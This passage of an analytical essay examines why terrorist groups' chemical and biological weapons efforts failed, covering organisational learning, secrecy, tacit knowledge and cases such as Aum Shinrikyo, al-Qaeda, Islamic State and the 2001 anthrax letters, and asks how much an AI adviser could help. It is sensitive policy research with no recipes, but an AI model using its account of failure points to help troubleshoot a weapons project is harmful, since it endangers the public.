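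Delay makes success less likely. If the project took twice as long, each member's chance of exposing it would rise to 19%, the best group size would fall to three, and the chance of success would fall to about 26%. Bad management that slows a project can therefore get a group caught, even if the group would eventually have solved its technical problems. A project that needed two separate skills, each as rare as the original one, would do best with seven members and would still have only a 30% chance of success.

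Unlike in the example, leaders of real groups can recruit people whose skills they already know, and can divide members into cells so that one arrest doesn't expose everybody. But cells make it harder to share knowledge, so ten skilled people split into cells may solve fewer problems than five who can talk freely.

### How groups learn, and why they stop

A failed attempt is useful if the group works out what went wrong. *Aptitude for Destruction* (Jackson et al., 2005), a RAND study of learning in terrorist groups, divides learning into four parts: acquiring information, interpreting it, distributing it to the members who need it, and storing it so that the group still has it after the people who found it are gone. Clever individuals may be enough for acquiring information, but the other three parts depend heavily on how members treat one another.

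Hierarchy and fear mainly make it harder for a programme to interpret its results. A scientist who expects punishment for failure has a reason to hide it, and the leader then bases the next decision on false information. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports that scientists in the Soviet programme faked results. In a roundtable on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, Lynn Eden points to Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's research on the failed nuclear programmes of Iraq and Libya, where frightened scientists and officials gave their dictators unrealistic accounts of their progress. The leader of a violent sect or terrorist cell may be even less likely to hear bad news, because members who disappoint the leader cannot easily resign.

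Rivalry makes people less willing to share what they know. The American and Soviet programmes both suffered from it, even though their governments could order people to cooperate. Terrorist groups also split over money and tactics. The Movement of the 2nd of June, a small West German leftist group, robbed several banks in 1975 and then broke into two factions over how to spend the proceeds. In a memoir of life with an Algerian Islamist group, Baya Gacemi describes how members killed a fundraiser, supposedly for informing. Some of his comrades believed that the killers wanted to hide their own thefts. Members of such a group seem unlikely to tell one another frankly about their mistakes.

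When a member dies, quits or goes to prison, the group loses any knowledge that person had not passed on. Written records preserve some of it, at the risk that Shapiro and Siegel describe, but they preserve tacit knowledge poorly. Police can therefore set a programme back without finding its laboratory, by removing members or forcing the rest to move.

Some terrorist groups learn well. The Provisional IRA, one of the groups in the RAND study, improved its bombs over many years, but it had frequent practice and could easily tell when a bomb had failed to explode. A group working on a mass-casualty weapon gets few trials, and it may be unable to tell whether an attempt failed because of the material, the equipment or the person using it. Better scientists would help, but they would also need leaders who let them repeat the work and report their results honestly.

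### Engineers among the militants

Technical education has been fairly common among terrorists. In CTC Sentinel, Peter Bergen recalls a study he and Swati Pandey published in 2006 on 79 jihadists behind five major attacks, including September 11 and the 2005 London bombings. All the masterminds had university degrees. More than half of the attackers had attended university, and more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject, most often engineering. The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog found a similar pattern in *Engineers of Jihad*. Bergen reports that they studied 335 militants, from jihadists to right-wing and leftist extremists, and engineering was by far the most popular subject among those who had gone to university.

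These findings suggest that many terrorists could follow a technical explanation, but they do not show that the groups had the right specialists. An engineer may know no microbiology, and al-Qaeda in Iraq had to appeal publicly for scientists. The 79 jihadists in the first study had carried out bombings and hijackings, which do not show whether they could have made a more difficult weapon.

Still, engineers are used to managing projects and finding faults, general skills that a weapons programme needs. If having engineers did so little to move groups beyond familiar methods, either the groups didn't want new methods or they lacked something that a technical degree doesn't provide. The education figures don't show which explanation is right.

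### Has newer biology removed the need for a practised team?

All five programmes that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied had ended, or lost their weapons work, by the end of the 1990s, and biology has changed a great deal since. Laboratories can now buy kits for tasks that once required practised skill. Machines carry out repetitive steps, and commercial firms perform others to order. If these products and services can replace that skill, a small group may no longer need the practised team whose absence explains many earlier failures.

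Eden raised a version of this objection in 2016. As the book was nearing completion, scientists had announced CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing technique that let them alter DNA faster and more precisely than was possible before. She asked what management and tacit knowledge the new tools would still require, and what they would make unnecessary. Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, pointed out that the Soviet failure with genetic engineering is a poor test of the technique because the programme had so many other problems, and a well-run laboratory might have succeeded with the same science.

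Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that new equipment works better for some users than for others. In a podcast summarised by George Mason University (2024), she says that new technologies, including AI, create problems that require new expertise to solve. A kit may make one step easy, but somebody still has to fit the steps together, notice when a result looks wrong and find out which step caused it. A researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whom Cross and Carus quote, expects AI to lower the barriers more at some stages than at others, depending on what the group can already do. They see the move from design to repeated physical testing as a significant bottleneck.

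Others think analysts have exaggerated how much protection tacit knowledge offers. Cross and Carus cite Brent and McKelvey (2025) and Luckey and colleagues (2025) as examples, although they don't share that view. Collins's distinction helps explain the disagreement. Some tacit knowledge stays unwritten only because nobody has asked the right question at the right moment, and an adviser who is always available could supply much of it. Such an adviser would help much less with skills that depend on unconscious habit. The old programmes can't show how much of the work falls into each category, because none of them had such an adviser. Laboratory trials with AI models are a better way to find out.

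The argument that groups would still have to coordinate and troubleshoot is strong, but it tends to assume a fixed team size. In the invented group described earlier, each member had a 20% chance of having the crucial skill. If a new tool doubled that to 40%, the best group size would fall from five members to three, and the group's chance of having the skill and avoiding exposure would rise from 40% to 57%. The smaller group would have fewer people to coordinate and fewer who might give it away, even if the tool made nobody better at coordination.

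Outsourcing helps a secret group less than it first appears to, because each supplier might notice something odd. If the group of three relied on two suppliers, each with the same 10% risk of exposing it, its chance of success would drop from 57% to 46%, and it would lose more than half of what it had gained from the tool.

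## What happened inside Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programmes?

Aum Shinrikyo had much of what other terrorist groups lack. Its leaders wanted to kill on a huge scale, its members included scientists, it had millions of dollars to spend, and the Japanese police largely left it alone for years. Between 1990 and 1995 it worked on both biological and chemical weapons. The biological weapons are not known to have hurt anyone, while the chemical weapons killed more than 20 people, far fewer than the group had hoped.

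### The evidence from death row

Most of what outsiders know about these programmes comes from Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), whose case study *Aum Shinrikyo* the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published in two editions. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, began interviewing imprisoned members in Tokyo in 2008. According to Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, nobody seems to have questioned them closely about biological weapons before then, because the Japanese authorities cared more about the chemical attacks, which had caused casualties. (Bleek helped with the early stages of the CNAS study, so he is not a fully independent reviewer.)

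Of the 25 interviews the study lists, 20 were with either Tomomasa Nakagawa, the leader's doctor, or Masami Tsuchiya, the group's best chemist. The account of the chemical work therefore comes largely from the people who did it. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, refused to talk, so the study relies on his colleagues for that part. Prison interviews lasted an hour at most, the prison did not allow recordings, and only two of the researchers spoke Japanese.

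Testimony like this is good evidence of who gave an order, who objected and what members thought they had made, especially when two people say the same thing separately. It is much weaker evidence of why a technical step failed, because the members often didn't know. Condemned men also have a reason to say they only followed orders. Danzig and colleagues took that motive seriously but mostly believed the men, partly because the courts had convicted them long before and they often spoke frankly about their own guilt. Both men put much of the blame on Hideo Murai, the group's head of science, who could not reply because an attacker had stabbed him to death in April 1995.

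The researchers also had to correct their first edition, which reported that Aum's sarin factory had produced a small amount of the nerve agent. They withdrew this claim in the second edition after more interviews. The same witnesses can't provide further corrections, because Japan hanged the leader and 12 followers in 2018. NPR (2018) reported that Shizue Takahashi, the widow of a subway worker, regretted this because she had wanted experts to learn more from them.

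### A yoga group that expected the end of the world

Chizuo Matsumoto, a nearly blind acupuncturist who later took the name Shoko Asahara, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984. The following year a magazine about the paranormal printed a photograph in which he appeared to float in the air, and it brought him many recruits. He told them that a catastrophe was coming and that they could prevent it if enough people gave up ordinary life. Later he said that only his followers would survive it, and finally that they should cause the catastrophe themselves.

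Followers who left ordinary life to become monks and nuns gave Aum everything they owned. Their number grew from three at the end of 1986 to 390 at the end of 1989, still far short of the 30,000 that Asahara said he needed. Total membership reached about 4,000 in 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. New members could also pay several thousand dollars to drink a vial of Asahara's blood. Endo had suggested a ritual of this kind, and Danzig and colleagues attribute his high rank largely to his religious and fundraising achievements, and less to his work in biology.

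Aum recruited heavily at universities. Murai had studied physics and worked in research at a steel company. Endo had trained in veterinary science, then studied viruses as a graduate student in Kyoto. Nakagawa was a newly qualified doctor, and Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry. Fumihiro Joyu, later the group's spokesman, had spent a month at Japan's space agency. They were clever and educated, but most had left their professions before gaining much experience.

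Asahara and his male lieutenants loved science fiction. Asahara had followers describe television cartoons to him and took ideas from the cartoons. Joyu recalled that the leaders discussed guns, nuclear weapons, plasma weapons and UFOs at a meeting in about 1993, and that Asahara told them to read science fiction and turn what they imagined into weapons. The group bought land in Australia in the hope of mining uranium. According to Bleek, several members also went to Serbia to search the inventor Nikola Tesla's papers for a machine that could cause earthquakes.

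### How the killing began

In September 1988 a follower drowned during religious training. Aum was seeking legal recognition as a religion, and Asahara asked his senior followers for advice but made it obvious that he wanted to hide the death. Nobody objected, so they burned the body and scattered the ashes in a lake. A friend of the dead man had seen what happened and decided a few months later to leave Aum. On Asahara's orders, senior members strangled him. Asahara then preached that an enlightened person may kill someone to save him from accumulating more bad karma.

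In November 1989 six members killed Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented the families of followers, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. Nakagawa, one of the killers, had become a monk only that August. He grew depressed after the murders, and Asahara had him locked for a month in a cell barely big enough to lie down in, with videos of Asahara's sermons playing day and night. Nakagawa told the CNAS team that he came out calmer and trusting Asahara more. When they asked whether any of the later violence had troubled him, he said that, unfortunately, it had not.

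Another member testified that Asahara always sent several people to commit a crime, so that they would watch each other. Those who took part could not easily leave, because they were now criminals too. The terrorist leaders Shapiro describes had to keep incriminating paperwork to control members they didn't trust. Aum could rely more on faith, fear and shared guilt, which left less evidence for the police to find but didn't help Asahara judge whether his scientists were competent.

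Before he attempted mass murder, Asahara ran for parliament with 24 followers in February 1990. The campaign cost Aum about $7 million, and he won 1,783 of roughly half a million votes. Many monks and nuns who had left the communes to campaign never came back. Asahara told those who remained that an international conspiracy had defeated them, and he decided that the public was not worth saving.

### Five years of biological failure

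Asahara had asked his lieutenants in 1989 which poison was strongest, and Murai had named botulinum toxin, which bacteria produce. After the election Asahara ordered Endo to make it. Aum produced hundreds of tons of liquid between March and July 1990 and released it 20 to 40 times. Its targets included the parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and nobody outside Aum noticed the releases.

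There had been signs that the liquid was harmless. One member fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but did not get sick. Nakagawa tested it on mice and found no clear effect, but a few died, which left him in some doubt. He later pointed out that the 1990 releases could be described as 20 to 40 attacks, as a single series or, since the liquid contained no toxin, as no attack at all.

The failure still helped Aum recruit. Asahara had told followers to come to a seminar on a distant island if they wanted to escape the coming disaster. About 1,000 people came, and many became monks or nuns.

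In October 1990 police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase and held them for about 50 days. The others expected a search and removed every trace of their weapons work. Endo's programme resumed in 1992, this time with anthrax. When the CNAS team asked why, Nakagawa said that everything depended on Asahara's moods.

Endo obtained only a harmless strain, of the kind that vets use to vaccinate animals. Nakagawa and Joyu both told the CNAS team that those involved knew about the strain and believed Endo had made it deadly through genetic engineering. Earlier writers had often assumed that the group got this strain through a clerical mistake. Joyu remembered Endo inviting him to look at the proof through a microscope, but his degree was in telecommunications, so he probably couldn't judge what he saw. Analysis of surviving samples has since shown that the strain was still harmless.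 A professor of microbiology told the team that even a skilled colleague had needed six months at a leading laboratory to learn comparable work, and that Endo would probably have failed.

In the summer of 1993 Aum sprayed tons of the material from a building in a residential part of Tokyo. It had considered buying a sprayer from Europe, but delivery would have taken two months, so Asahara had his followers build one. It kept breaking. Neighbours complained about the stench, and the police came and took samples. According to Bleek, nobody tested them until after the subway attack in 1995. Aum moved the work to its compound near Mount Fuji and tried again, with the same result. Nakagawa and another leader, Kiyohide Hayakawa, had accidentally breathed some of the material without getting ill, and they suspected that it did not work. Endo blamed the sprayer. Asahara came to believe that American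 warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make terrorists waste their time.

### Sarin

In June 1993 Murai told Tsuchiya that enemies might attack Aum with chemical weapons and asked him to find out how to detect them. Tsuchiya says he thought the project was defensive. He worked mainly from the scientific literature and made 10 to 20 grams of sarin within about a month, after which Murai ordered about 70 tons.

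The factory, which Aum called Satyan No. 7, cost an estimated $30 million and employed about 100 followers. Asahara wanted it to make two tons of sarin a day. Workers built it in such a hurry that the pipes leaked, and in July 1994 a tank overflowed and sent fumes outside the building. Nakagawa blamed Murai and the engineer Kazuyoshi Takizawa, who he thought had simply tried to run a laboratory procedure at factory scale. Joyu tried and failed to hire a Russian chemical engineer with relevant experience. Japan's Ministry of Justice says Asahara "nearly completed" the plant, but according to the CNAS account, it had made no usable sarin by the time it stopped in December 1994. All the sarin Aum used came from much smaller laboratory batches.

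The managers also interfered in the laboratory. Murai gave Tsuchiya assistants who outranked him, and several other projects to do at the same time, from hallucinogenic drugs to explosives. When Tsuchiya and Nakagawa disagreed over how to carry out one step, the group adopted Nakagawa's method because Takizawa sided with him. Tsuchiya complained to Murai in April 1994 and got a severe scolding. (This is Tsuchiya's version, and he naturally thought his own method was better.)

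Aum first used sarin in November 1993, against Daisaku Ikeda, the leader of a rival religious movement, but the attack had no effect. For a second attempt on Ikeda in December, Murai designed a truck to release the sarin and gave the workers about a week to build it. Takizawa warned him that it would catch fire, but Murai told him to build it anyway, and it caught fire during the attack. The driver, Tomomitsu Niimi, was badly poisoned and survived only because his companions had an antidote. Aum then built a better truck.

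### Matsumoto and Tokyo

On 27 June 1994 Aum members drove the second truck to the city of Matsumoto to kill judges who were about to rule on a land dispute involving the group. The wind carried the gas into neighbouring homes. The judges survived, but eight other people died, one of them in 2008 after years of illness. Danzig and colleagues put the number of injured at 200, while Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency puts it at 140 in *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*.

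On 1 January 1995 news reports said that police had found traces of sarin production in soil near the Mount Fuji compound. Aum's leaders panicked and ordered Nakagawa to destroy the stock, which included about 20 litres of sarin. In March they learned that a police raid was imminent, and on 18 March they planned an attack on the Tokyo subway. Nakagawa had kept back one ingredient, and from it Tsuchiya made six or seven litres of a crude mixture about half as potent as the sarin used at Matsumoto.

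On the morning of 20 March, five members carrying a total of 11 bags boarded trains that ran through Kasumigaseki, near the police headquarters. They managed to puncture eight of the bags.

The reported death toll depends mainly on the date of the source. Prosecutors at Asahara's trial began with 11 dead, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* still gives 12, from a 2010 American government report. The official Japanese figure is 13. ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* and Japan Today report that a 14th victim died in 2020 from the after-effects, so 14 is the best current count. The number of injured depends on who is counted. PSIA counts more than 5,800 people who received compensation under a relief law, and a broader count of victims comes to 6,252. Danzig and colleagues think perhaps a few hundred suffered serious physical injury, although some victims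 still had problems with memory and coordination more than seven years later.

### Why the chemists got further

Aum's chemical weapons programme got further than its biological one partly because Tsuchiya was a better chemist than Endo was a biologist. Endo's training was in viruses, but both of the weapons he worked on came from bacteria. Danzig and colleagues argue that there were also more general reasons, which could hold back another group even if it had a better biologist.

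A chemist with ordinary training can learn much of what they need by reading, they write, whereas growing an unfamiliar microbe takes practice, like a sport or a foreign language. Switching microbes also meant almost starting over, so Endo's years with botulinum did little to prepare him for anthrax. More people know how to run a chemical plant than how to grow dangerous bacteria in bulk, although Aum never mastered either. The chemists could also find suitable materials more easily.

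The chemists also got feedback much faster. Tsuchiya could find out within an hour how good a batch was. When an attack failed, Aum's leaders knew that they had real sarin and that the fault lay elsewhere, so they improved the truck. Endo's colleagues never knew whether the microbe, the storage or the sprayer had failed, so Endo could keep blaming the sprayer. He outranked Tsuchiya and kept lobbying for his own weapons. In November 1993 Aum attacked Ikeda with sarin and botulinum on the same day, apparently so that Endo could claim some of the credit.

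### Why the police did not stop Aum

Police had a reason to investigate Aum from the beginning, because Sakamoto's killers dropped an Aum badge in his home. But officers did not go to question the group for 16 days, and by then Asahara was in Germany. After the Matsumoto attack, investigators found weedkiller in one victim's house and focused on him. Yuji Nakamura, a lawyer for the victims of the subway attack, told ABC News that the attack "could have been prevented" if police had linked Aum to its earlier crimes.

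Religious organisations in Japan enjoyed wide freedom, and Aum fiercely defended its own. It had won legal recognition in 1989 by pressuring officials with protests and threatening to sue the governor of Tokyo. Responsibility was split between local police forces. The columnist David Ignatius, quoted by Wittes (2011) in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, points out that no Japanese statute specifically banned making poison gas, so evidence of sarin production was not enough for a prosecution. Police finally planned their raid because a fingerprint tied a member to a kidnapping.

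The police did little, but what they did had large effects. The arrests of 1990 shut down all the weapons work, and the complaints of 1993 forced the anthrax project to move. In 1995, Aum feared a search and destroyed about three times as much sarin as it later used in Tokyo, and the sarin it destroyed was probably stronger. The police achieved most of this without knowing what they were interrupting. But the last raid also prompted the subway attack, which Aum carried out when it heard that the police were coming.

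The risk of exposure was clearly much lower for Aum than in the earlier invented example, in which each member had a 10% chance of giving the group away. At that rate, the chance that 100 factory workers would all keep the secret is about one in 38,000. Most of Aum's workers didn't know what they were building, and Aum imprisoned or killed people who might talk. Evidence still got out as fumes, smells and contaminated soil, but nobody acted on it for months. A group that had no large compound and faced more alert police would have found it much harder to keep going for five years.

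Aum's secrecy, which the police had not forced on it, also hampered its weapons programmes. The leaders gave the important work to about a dozen trusted people, mostly themselves, so a land dispute in 1990 could hold up a weapons programme. They chose only from their followers, and Endo, a virologist, ended up in charge of the work on bacteria. Secrecy also meant that they could not ask an outside expert whether he was right.

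### Who knew better at the time?

Most of Aum's failures had several causes. The table lists the causes that seem most important and shows whether anyone in the group had reason for doubt.

| Failure | Main causes | Did anyone know better? |
|---|---|---|
| Botulinum, 1990 | Missing knowledge, poor practical skill | There were warning signs, but Nakagawa was unsure |
| Anthrax, 1993 | Poor practical skill, Endo's rank, secrecy that ruled out a second opinion | Nakagawa and Hayakawa had doubts |
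| Home-made sprayers | Haste, Asahara's refusal to wait | The breakdowns were obvious |
| First sarin truck | Haste, Murai's management | Takizawa predicted the fire |
| Sarin factory | Missing engineering experience, haste, Asahara's impossible target | Tsuchiya says he was reluctant from the start |
| Weak sarin in Tokyo | Haste, after fear of the police had led Aum to destroy its stock | Tsuchiya knew he was improvising |

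In nearly every row, someone had at least part of the right answer but either lacked the rank to insist on it or never tried to.

### What does the case prove?

One reading of Aum's failure is that mass-casualty terrorism is very hard. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* argues that if a group with Aum's resources and dedication could not build a biological weapon, doing so must be far harder than people often claim. Bleek adds that the failure had several causes, any one of which would have been enough. If Endo had obtained a dangerous microbe, he would probably have struggled to grow it. If he had grown it, he and his colleagues would almost certainly have infected themselves, and their sprayers would still have reached few other people.

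The other reading is based on Aum's persistence. Its leaders kept going through accidents, arrests and five years of failed attacks. They moved from biology to chemistry, built a second truck after the first one burned, and eventually killed people with a nerve agent. Danzig and colleagues compare the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which an empty chamber is no evidence that the next one is empty. In a summary that Wittes reproduces, they write that failures "may be less a source of comfort than a warning". Nakagawa believed that Aum would have been mass-producing sarin within a few more years.

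*Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes the failures in Aum's weapons programmes to fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership. Such faults can evidently defeat even a rich group, but a less fanciful and more patient one might not have them. Experts disagreed from the beginning about whether such a group would emerge. *Profiling WMD Terrorism Threat* reports that many saw the subway attack as a "qualitative leap" that other groups would soon imitate, while other experts expected terrorists to stay with familiar weapons.

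The pessimistic reading fits the chemical programme fairly well. Aum had a real weapon, knew it was real and was getting better at using it, and a panic in January was part of the reason the toll in Tokyo was not higher. The reading is much less convincing for the biological programme. A group learns from persistence only if it can tell what went wrong, and after five years Endo's colleagues still did not know whether any of his products had ever worked.

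How much a good adviser would have helped Aum depends on how many obstacles it faced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project must get past five independent obstacles and has a 30% chance at each. Its chance of success is about 1 in 400. Removing one obstacle would raise that to about 1 in 120, and removing three would raise it to about 1 in 11. "A few correctable errors" is therefore alarming only if there were few other obstacles. Bleek's account suggests that the biological programme did face others.

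An AI model that answered Aum's questions could have helped with some of its problems. Asahara could have learned from it that a virologist was the wrong person for the job and that what Endo saw through his microscope proved nothing. Murai could have learned that building a factory takes more than enlarging a laboratory. The model might have mattered most as a second opinion, because Aum could not consult a human expert without letting in another person who might talk. Using a model would have avoided that risk, though the company running it might have noticed the questions. Good advice could also have hindered Aum by persuading Asahara sooner that biology was hopeless, but he might then have turned to chemistry three years earlier.

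Much of what went wrong would still have gone wrong if Aum had had an AI model. Endo would still have needed hands-on practice, and Asahara would still have wanted two tons a day. Murai ignored a correct warning about the truck from the man building it. He might have listened to a model, since he loved technology and a model would have had no rank in Aum for him to look down on, or he might have asked it only how to finish the truck by the end of the week. And in March 1995, when Aum's leaders already knew that the police were coming, Tsuchiya would still have had only two days to work.

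## What do other weapons programmes and incident databases show?

Aum Shinrikyo was an unusual sect, and its case alone cannot show which of its problems other attackers would share. The five cases in the table differ in size, ideology, weapon and how freely the attackers could operate.

| Case | Motive | Organisation | Resources | Outcome | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshees, 1984 | Winning a county election | Small inner circle of a commune | Commune's money and medical laboratory | 751 ill, no deaths | Modest aims |
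| Al-Qaeda, before and after 2001 | Killing enemies in large numbers | Central leadership, later scattered networks | Money, and Afghan camps until 2001 | No working biological weapon | Wrong specialists, then no safe base |
| Al-Qaeda in Iraq, 2006–07 | Spreading terror during an insurgency | Bomb-making cells | Industrial chlorine | About 20 attacks, in which the explosives did the killing | A poor weapon |
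| Islamic State, 2014–17 | Battlefield advantage and fear | Official programme with hundreds of staff | A city, a university and tax income | Dozens of reported attacks, few confirmed deaths | Modest expertise, dependence on territory |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Saving a career, according to prosecutors | One person, according to prosecutors | A government laboratory | 5 dead, 17 ill | Probably the sender's own choice of scale |

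### Poisoning for votes

The Rajneeshees were followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh who had built a commune in rural Oregon. In 1984 his secretary and a few associates put salmonella in restaurant food in a nearby town to test whether they could make enough residents too ill to vote in a county election. The poisoning made 751 people ill but killed nobody, and the group did not repeat it on election day.

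Aum's biologists harmed no one in five years. The Rajneeshees harmed many people, but they chose a much easier task. They used a common cause of food poisoning, and a nurse in the inner circle already ran the commune's medical laboratory. Because they were not trying to kill people, they did not have to attempt the steps at which Aum failed.

Health officials at first blamed careless restaurant workers. The real cause became known a year later, after the guru fell out with his inner circle and publicly accused his former secretary.

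### Al-Qaeda hires the wrong people

Al-Qaeda wanted to kill far more people but achieved less. *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (Leitenberg, 2018) describes its biological work in Afghanistan as a "mildly serious effort" with no results. The group paid a Pakistani microbiologist with a doctorate to buy equipment in Europe and find a dangerous strain of anthrax, but he failed. It gave the laboratory work to a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree who had run blood and urine tests for his country's army. Two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists also offered advice, but it was no use to a biological programme.

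Al-Qaeda could evidently find educated sympathisers, but they came from the wrong fields or lacked experience, much like Aum's virologist. Al-Qaeda also had only about two years, since Zawahiri's memo about biological weapons dates from 1999 and the American-led invasion ended the Afghan work in late 2001. Its failure in that time, with an unqualified man in charge, is weak evidence of what it could have done in ten years under a better leader.

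After 2001 al-Qaeda no longer had a country where it could work undisturbed. Leitenberg dismisses the reports of its biological plots in Europe as spurious or trivial. The most alarming chemical plot came in April 2004, when Jordan announced that it had stopped a network led by Abu Musab al-Zarqawi from attacking its intelligence headquarters in Amman. Strack (2017) reports in *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* that the plotters meant to use trucks carrying up to 20 tons of chemicals, partly to create a toxic cloud over the city. Leitenberg obtained the list of chemicals from the Jordanian authorities and says nearly all were explosives, with a very small amount of pesticide. If he is right, the plot was for an enormous truck bomb, and many accounts of chemical terrorism have misclassified it.

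### Chlorine in Iraq

Zarqawi's network became al-Qaeda in Iraq. *Islamic State Chemical Weapons* (Binder, Quigley and Tinsley, 2018) counts about 20 attacks between October 2006 and June 2007 in which the group added chlorine to vehicle bombs. The early attempts went badly, but the bombers improved with practice. In March 2007 they coordinated two or three large attacks, one of which exposed as many as 300 civilians to chlorine.

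Even so, Strack writes that the chlorine made the bombs no deadlier than the explosives alone. The attacks stopped soon after March. Binder and colleagues suggest that the Iraqi government had cut off chlorine shipments, or that a revolt by Sunni tribes and the arrival of more American troops had made it harder for the group to operate. Strack cites the arrest of one of the group's leaders. These explanations could all be true, and the group had gained so little from chlorine that it had no strong reason to start again.

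Another Iraqi insurgent group, the al-Abud network, tried to get something more lethal. Starting in late 2003, it recruited two chemists, one after the other, to make a nerve agent and sulfur mustard, which burns and blisters the skin and lungs. Sympathetic businessmen supplied the materials. Leitenberg calls both chemists incompetent, and neither produced what the network had asked for. American investigators had broken up the network by June 2004, yet their official report described its work as mature and the threat as severe, which Leitenberg says was false. The network had money and suppliers, but it had no way of knowing that the men who called themselves chemists were not good enough until they failed.

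### What territory gave Islamic State

Capturing the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014 let Islamic State avoid many of the problems that secret programmes face. UNITAD's *ISIL (Da'esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq*, a factsheet from the UN team that investigated the group's crimes, describes how Islamic State took over the University of Mosul's laboratories and put its own scientists to work there. The group could even advertise for staff. According to UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*, hundreds of people worked on chemical weapons, including recruits from as far away as the United States and France. The committee in charge of all the group's arms production had more than $1 million a month to spend, only part of which went to chemical weapons.

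Islamic State's programme developed at least eight toxic substances and turned two of them, chlorine and sulfur mustard, into weapons. By the summer of 2015 the group was firing mustard in mortar bombs. Strack writes that no other non-state group had made a banned chemical agent and delivered it by projectile. Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, approved bonuses for fighters who used the weapons. UN News reports that he personally ordered an attack on the town of Taza Khurmatu in March 2016 to cause as many casualties as possible. At least 27 of the rockets fired at the town contained mustard. Thousands of people sought medical treatment, and two children died.

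Two deaths is a very small toll for a group with its own city, hundreds of staff and a leader who had ordered mass casualties. Strack attributes the poor results mainly to limited expertise. Some recruits had reportedly worked in Saddam Hussein's chemical programme, but Strack thinks they were probably junior. There is no public evidence that the group ever made a nerve agent. Leitenberg doubts most of the stories about foreign experts and thinks a single Frenchman was responsible for the group's mustard agent.

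Islamic State had far more organisational capacity than Aum but still lacked skill, which counts against the view that poor organisation is what holds terrorists back. A good technical adviser might have helped it more than it would have helped any other group in the table. On the other hand, Binder and colleagues doubt that the leaders cared much about the chemical weapons programme. They surveyed more than 80 issues of the group's magazines and newspaper and found no mention of chemical weapons, even in issues that appeared within a week of a chemical attack. The group boasted about small skirmishes and its drones, so it would probably have boasted about its mustard agent too if it had been proud of the results. Perhaps the leaders feared their supporters' disapproval, or the programme was the pet project of a few members.

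Ability and justification do not explain who uses these weapons either. *Islamic State and Al-Nusra* (Chapman, 2017) compares two jihadist groups in the same war. Both could carry out basic chemical attacks and had the same religious and retaliatory arguments for them, but they used the weapons in different patterns.

Territory also made the programme an easy target. In February 2016 American special forces captured one of its leading figures, Suleiman Daoud al-Bakkar, and used what he told them to bomb its sites. Strack writes that these losses greatly increased the effort needed to hide and run the programme, relative to what the weapons achieved. He adds that from early 2017 small drones gave the group a cheaper way to harass enemy troops. He found no recorded chemical attacks between the group's loss of Mosul in mid-2017 and that October, when he was writing.

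The group did try once to pass its knowledge on to amateurs abroad. In July 2017 Australian police arrested two brothers in Sydney who had been following instructions from a controller in Syria for building a device to release poison gas. They had obtained some of the ingredients, but were reportedly still "a mile and a half away" from a device that would work. This is about the closest thing on record to a test of how much a remote adviser can help untrained people, but we can learn little from it because the police intervened before anyone could see whether the advice was good enough.

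### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, was solely responsible. If the FBI was right, his case challenges the view that organisational problems are the main obstacle to such attacks. An expert insider working alone doesn't have to recruit, pay or trust anyone, and he can notice his own mistakes without having to admit them to a leader.

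The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) is the official account. Investigators spent seven years on the case, interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses and considered over 1,000 possible suspects. One was Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the same laboratory, whom they later cleared. In 2007 they concluded that the spores in the letters descended from a flask that Ivins had created and maintained. They ruled out the other people with access to the flask and found that he had worked suspicious hours in the laboratory just before each mailing. They argued that he had a motive because his life's work seemed likely to fail unless something unexpected happened. Ivins died of an overdose in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek charges, so no court tested the evidence.

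The FBI had asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the science used in its investigation. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with Ivins's flask being the source but did not prove it, and the Justice Department had overstated the strength of the link. The committee also found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill the work had required, and thought it could have taken anywhere from two or three days to several months. KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011) reports that the committee disputed the FBI's claim that only Ivins had the necessary knowledge.

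The US Department of Justice's *FBI and Justice Department Response to NAS Review* replied that the investigation as a whole had decided the case and that science alone rarely decides a case. Both sides can be right, because the NAS committee did not examine the police work and took no view on anyone's guilt.

The doubt about Ivins is therefore real, but it matters less here than it would in a courtroom. The spores belonged to a strain that scientists had isolated in 1981 and then kept in laboratories, and nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of it. The sender was most likely somebody with access to such a laboratory, whether or not it was Ivins. (The committee did learn, very late, of inconsistent traces of the strain's DNA at an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly worked on anthrax. Nobody could grow anthrax from those samples, and the committee wanted a fuller review.)

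An insider depends on a lawful organisation. The army gave Ivins a laboratory, dangerous microbes, a salary and a legitimate reason to work with anthrax. A terrorist group has to provide all of this for itself and keep it secret. An AI model could give an outsider some of the insider's knowledge, but not the anthrax or a legitimate reason to work with it. The insider would gain least from a model, because he is already an expert.

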